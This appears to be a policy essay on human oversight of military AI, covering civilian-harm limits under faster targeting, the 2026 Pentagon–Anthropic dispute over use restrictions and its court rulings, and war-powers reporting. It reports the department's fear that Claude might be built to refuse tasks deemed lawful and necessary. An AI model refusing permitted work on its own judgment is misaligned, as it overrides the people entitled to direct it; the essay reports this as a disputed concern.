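The national policies give little guidance on escalation. The Pentagon's January strategy promotes AI for deterrence but has no rule on who decides whether to escalate when software suggests it. A policy could require a headquarters to tell ministers when software has proposed something beyond the limits they set, and what the software didn't take into account. The French ethics committee recommends a similar duty to report upwards for changes in automation.

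### How many deaths, and how many minutes?

Political leaders sometimes set the acceptable level of civilian harm themselves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any planned air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved them all, according to General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign.

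A limit like that applies to each strike, so faster targeting can increase the total harm it allows even if the number stays the same. Suppose the average approved strike is expected to kill two civilians, well below the limit. At 20 strikes a day, the expected toll is 40. If software lets the force find and hit 200 targets a day, the expected toll is 400. Each strike may still be lawful, and a more intense campaign might end the war sooner and save lives overall. But a minister who leaves the limit alone has accepted ten times the expected daily harm, perhaps without noticing there was a decision to make.

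The time for checking each target shrinks in the same way. Ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day have 100 hours between them, which allows five hours for each of 20 targets but only half an hour for each of 200. A leader who orders a faster campaign without adding reviewers has therefore chosen shorter checks, whatever the policy says about human judgement.

None of the nine states appears to have published a minimum time for checking a target, or a rule requiring a minister to set one. A general policy can't sensibly set one minimum for every battle, but before approving a particular campaign, a minister could ask for the expected number of civilian deaths per day and the minutes available to check each target.

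### Who may forbid a use?

The most public dispute over limits on military AI in 2026 was between the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for defence users permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

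In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. When Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026, he called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and by early March Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

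The government's case is partly about democracy. Trump wrote that the decision on how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The department also argued that it had to be able to rely on a tool in war and couldn't trust a supplier that builds restrictions into its model and disputes what the contract allows. The department asked only for lawful uses, so Congress could still forbid any use it disliked.

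Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His argument was about what Claude could do. Anthropic didn't think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law gave too little protection. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

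Neither side disputed that the department could buy its AI elsewhere. The lawsuits were about whether it could also keep Anthropic out of other companies' defence work. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that it could not. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the statute. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger.

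In the other case, however, a federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explains the designation's legal basis. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the department obtains vital AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

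Those two judges formed the majority that upheld the designation on 25 September. They held that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. They accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but thought its actions mattered under the law, not its motives, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery. The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"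 as a risk of this kind, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't stop other agencies from buying it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*) and that American companies could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026).

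Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request for a rehearing (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A Trump-aligned think tank backed the Pentagon (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

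On the same day, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his complaint that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The limits he described are broader than the two restrictions over which the California court said the talks broke down.

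Neither court decided whether the armed forces may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. If Anthropic wins, a supplier can keep its limits without this penalty, but the department can still choose a supplier that sets no limits. Companies can also change their limits quickly. Erskine and Miller describe how OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, keeping a narrower one on weapons, and how in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build weapons. Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped anyone from using Claude to advise a president on war.

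### What Congress has required

A contract for "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to the law, which makes Congress more important. So far Congress has mostly asked for information. It requires notice of changes to the directive on autonomous weapons, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. These reports could help members spot a change in policy, but they don't prevent one.

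Congress has been more cautious about prohibitions. The same act's provision on nuclear launch is a statement of policy, and a 2023 bill that would have denied money for launches by autonomous systems did not become law. Erskine mentions another proposal, the Five AIs Act, as a model for testing how the AI systems of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand interact, including when set against each other. Such tests might reveal a dangerous interaction before a crisis, but someone would still have to decide who may act on the systems' advice.

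None of these measures deals with AI-generated evidence for starting a war. The obvious place for Congress to add such a rule is the 1973 law, which already requires a report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. A short amendment could require the president to disclose, in secret if necessary, whether AI produced any of the warnings the president acted on and who had checked them.

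### Do existing rules already cover these choices?

A defence official could reply that an AI policy is the wrong place for any of this. Constitutions assign the decision to go to war, cabinets have their own procedures, and secret orders already set out what commanders may do in self-defence and what they must refer upwards. A defence ministry has no authority to instruct a parliament or a president. Intelligence agencies also have their own standards. In the United States, for example, a directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, whether or not those methods use AI.

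This reply is right about who decides. AI doesn't transfer Congress's power to declare war, and a sentence in a Pentagon directive repeating that power would add nothing. The official also has a good case for keeping some rules secret. An enemy who knew exactly what would trigger an automatic military response could stay just below the threshold for it, or provoke it on purpose.

Existing rules do less to ensure that decision-makers are well informed. The House of Commons debated the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and voted for it. The official inquiry later found that ministers had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with a certainty that the intelligence didn't justify. The vote didn't protect against this, because most members couldn't examine the evidence. Members would find an AI forecast even harder to question if ministers couldn't explain it. The standards for intelligence analysts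 may not help, because a forecast could reach the cabinet from a military headquarters or a contractor.

War powers procedures also depend on somebody deciding to use force at an identifiable moment. When a drone returns fire, the important choice may have come years earlier, when an official approved a software setting as part of a purchase. In that case, no cabinet would have discussed it as a decision about war, so none of the usual procedures would have applied.

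Secret orders can control a commander, but they can't reassure a parliament that hasn't seen them. They also can't inform an adversary, which might act more cautiously if it learns that only humans can order a counter-attack, or less cautiously if it guesses that a machine can.

The missing rules could be short, and they needn't be in a defence AI policy. A cabinet's own procedures could require any assessment that supports the use of force to identify which parts came from AI, give the system's record on similar questions, and name an official who reached a view without using the system. The prime minister would then have known, before she discussed a first strike, that the 78% figure came from a model nobody had been able to test on more than a handful of invasions.
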